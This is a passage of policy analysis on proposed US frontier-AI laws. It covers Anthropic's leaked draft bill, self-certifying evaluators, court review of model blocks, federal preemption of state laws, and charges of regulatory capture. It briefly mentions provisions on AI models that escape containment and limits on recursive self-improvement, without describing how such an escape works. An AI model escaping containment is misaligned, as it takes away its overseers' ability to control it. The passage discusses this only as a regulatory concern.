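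Aviation is also an imperfect model. American regulators had decades of experience with aircraft when they certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and they still delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI agency with fewer experts and newer tests would be under even more pressure to rely on the companies it was supposed to check.

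Amodei went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and the pace of frontier development. They would let the government block risky training as well as releases. He also wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one, and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

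A waiting period is a simple rule, and an inspector could check compliance from a company's records if the law clearly defined "much stronger". Like a minimum period between training and release, it would reduce what a company gains by rushing its tests. But nobody knows whether 60 days is long enough to find a hidden danger, so legislators would be choosing a precise number on weak evidence.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

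Between these two essays, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have required outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) praised the draft's provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research, but called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. Critics focused on who could become an evaluator, what the Commerce Department could require, and how hard it would be to stop a dangerous model.

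#### Evaluators who certify themselves

The draft set no standards for evaluators and did not require them to have a licence, so evaluators could certify themselves. LawAI's Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

The evaluator's quality could make a large difference. In the earlier example of 100 planned releases, 10 of them unsafe, about 1.1% of the released models would be unsafe if the evaluator catches nine in ten unsafe models, and about 7.5% if it catches three in ten. If both evaluators' certificates satisfy the law, a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to hire the weaker one.

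Pollution audits provide good evidence of this problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

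A pollution reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model, so the same reforms might achieve less for frontier AI. The experiment still suggests that licensing evaluators isn't enough if developers can choose and pay them. A regulator could assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a fee on the industry, though this would be hard while so few organisations are qualified.

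In his June essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government to authorise and inspect private evaluators. The draft came four months later and omitted this protection.

#### No power to set standards

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This is partly defensible because an agency may write standards too early or under political pressure, and Schuett and colleagues also warn against being too specific at the start. But their plan depends on adding detail as people learn more. Under the draft, that would have taken another act of Congress, even though Anthropic expects AI to advance extremely fast.

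#### Court approval before a block

To stop a model, Commerce would have had to petition a federal court and make its own case that the model was dangerous, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

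Suppose a block would cost the developer and its users $100 million, while releasing the model carries a 20% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so a judge who compared the two would approve the block. A list that mentions only the costs of acting could easily sway a close decision, even though a judge would probably consider the danger when deciding whether Commerce had proved its case.

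The argument for involving a court is serious, because a commerce secretary answers to the president. An administration that could stop any company's product might threaten one whose leaders had criticised it. The threat might work without a formal order, which would leave the company nothing to challenge. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic, and thinks the draft reflects a company trying to protect itself. Amodei had asked in June for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and a judge whose job doesn't depend on the president is an obvious one.

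The court does not have to act first, though. A developer can release a model to millions of people in a day, and if it publishes the weights, no later order can recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act immediately, but would require a written reason, a time limit and a prompt hearing. This seems a better compromise, because the government would soon have to justify a mistaken or spiteful order. Under the bill, the secretary appoints the head of the new office for no fixed term. Giving that official some protection from dismissal would make the compromise stronger still.

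#### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He called the wording on preemption "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz thought the reply missed the central problem. In his view, people usually circulate a bill that asks for what they want, so an opening offer this weak suggested that Anthropic would accept a weak law.

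EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December that he had never read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. He took responsibility for the mistakes, which 华尔街见闻 says included making the text look like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. His account may well be true, and the November essay is much more demanding than the draft. But the essay gives only principles and leaves open who licenses the evaluators and what a judge must weigh, so Anthropic's next legislative text will be better evidence of what it supports.

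### When a federal law is also a ceiling

The effect of a minimal federal law depends on whether it preempts state law. If Congress required only a published safety framework and left states free to add duties, Illinois could still require its annual audit. If the same law displaced state safety laws, Illinois could no longer require the audit, and the federal requirement would be a ceiling as well as a floor. Someone could therefore reasonably support a short federal bill without preemption but oppose it if preemption were added.

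As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford found in their comparison that none of the bills they covered would preempt stronger state laws. The sponsors may have changed the text, or Hashim, Irwin and Ford may have read this narrower clause as leaving stronger laws in place.

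Where the July text displaces state law, it would mostly require more than the states do now. For example, it would extend outside audits to developers in California and New York and cover more incidents. Later, though, it could keep requirements weaker than those the states might otherwise have adopted.

Suppose the federal law is too weak and each of five active states has a 10% chance per year of passing a stronger one. The probability that at least one state does so within three years is about 79%. If only Congress can act, and its chance is also 10% per year, the probability is about 27%. These numbers are invented, and states copy one another, so their decisions are not independent. But a system with more legislatures has more opportunities to correct a mistake.

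Having five states legislate also creates more chances to pass a badly designed law. Because developers usually sell one model nationwide, a single state can impose its mistake on people who can't vote there. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard for this reason, and catastrophic risks do cross state lines.

Anthropic's draft would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. California is now asking a court for an order against OpenAI under the state's old public nuisance law, and a clause like the draft's might prevent some such orders. In that case, the draft would have replaced a slow but flexible state remedy with a federal one that was difficult to use.

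Congress could limit the harm from a mistake without giving up a national standard. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress could also limit preemption to state duties for which a federal duty at least as strong is in force. This would fix a flaw in the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't tie its preemption to its federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, for instance on free speech grounds, the bill might still block the state laws they were meant to replace.

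### Capture, expert opinion and the prospects for a law

Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when the rules, or the officials who apply them, come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Other critics accused Amodei of using strict rules to suppress open models, whose weights anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's.

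The charge deserves attention, because Amodei admits he drafted parts of bills himself. Testing and audits also have fixed costs that a large company can bear more easily than a small one. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act reduce this advantage, since only about five companies would have the heaviest duties. Open models are a harder case because a developer can't withdraw one once people have copied it, so even a fair standard might require more testing before release.

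A company can also capture regulation by keeping the rules weak. The leaked draft is better evidence for this kind of capture than for a plan to exclude competitors, because its self-certified evaluators would have been cheap for everyone. The remedy for both kinds is much the same. Legislators should judge each clause by whom it protects, and make sure that the companies they regulate don't choose the evaluators or write the standards.

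Experts agree about good practice more than these disputes suggest. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 paper by Schuett and other researchers, surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society. About 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and commission attacks on their own safeguards. However, someone could support all five practices without wanting a law to require them. The survey also predates every frontier AI law now in force.

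None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats then take control of both chambers, and their leaders have joined the calls for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

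States may therefore act first. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed for laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that are stronger than SB 53. Each one that passes would add duties for developers that a federal law with preemption could remove.
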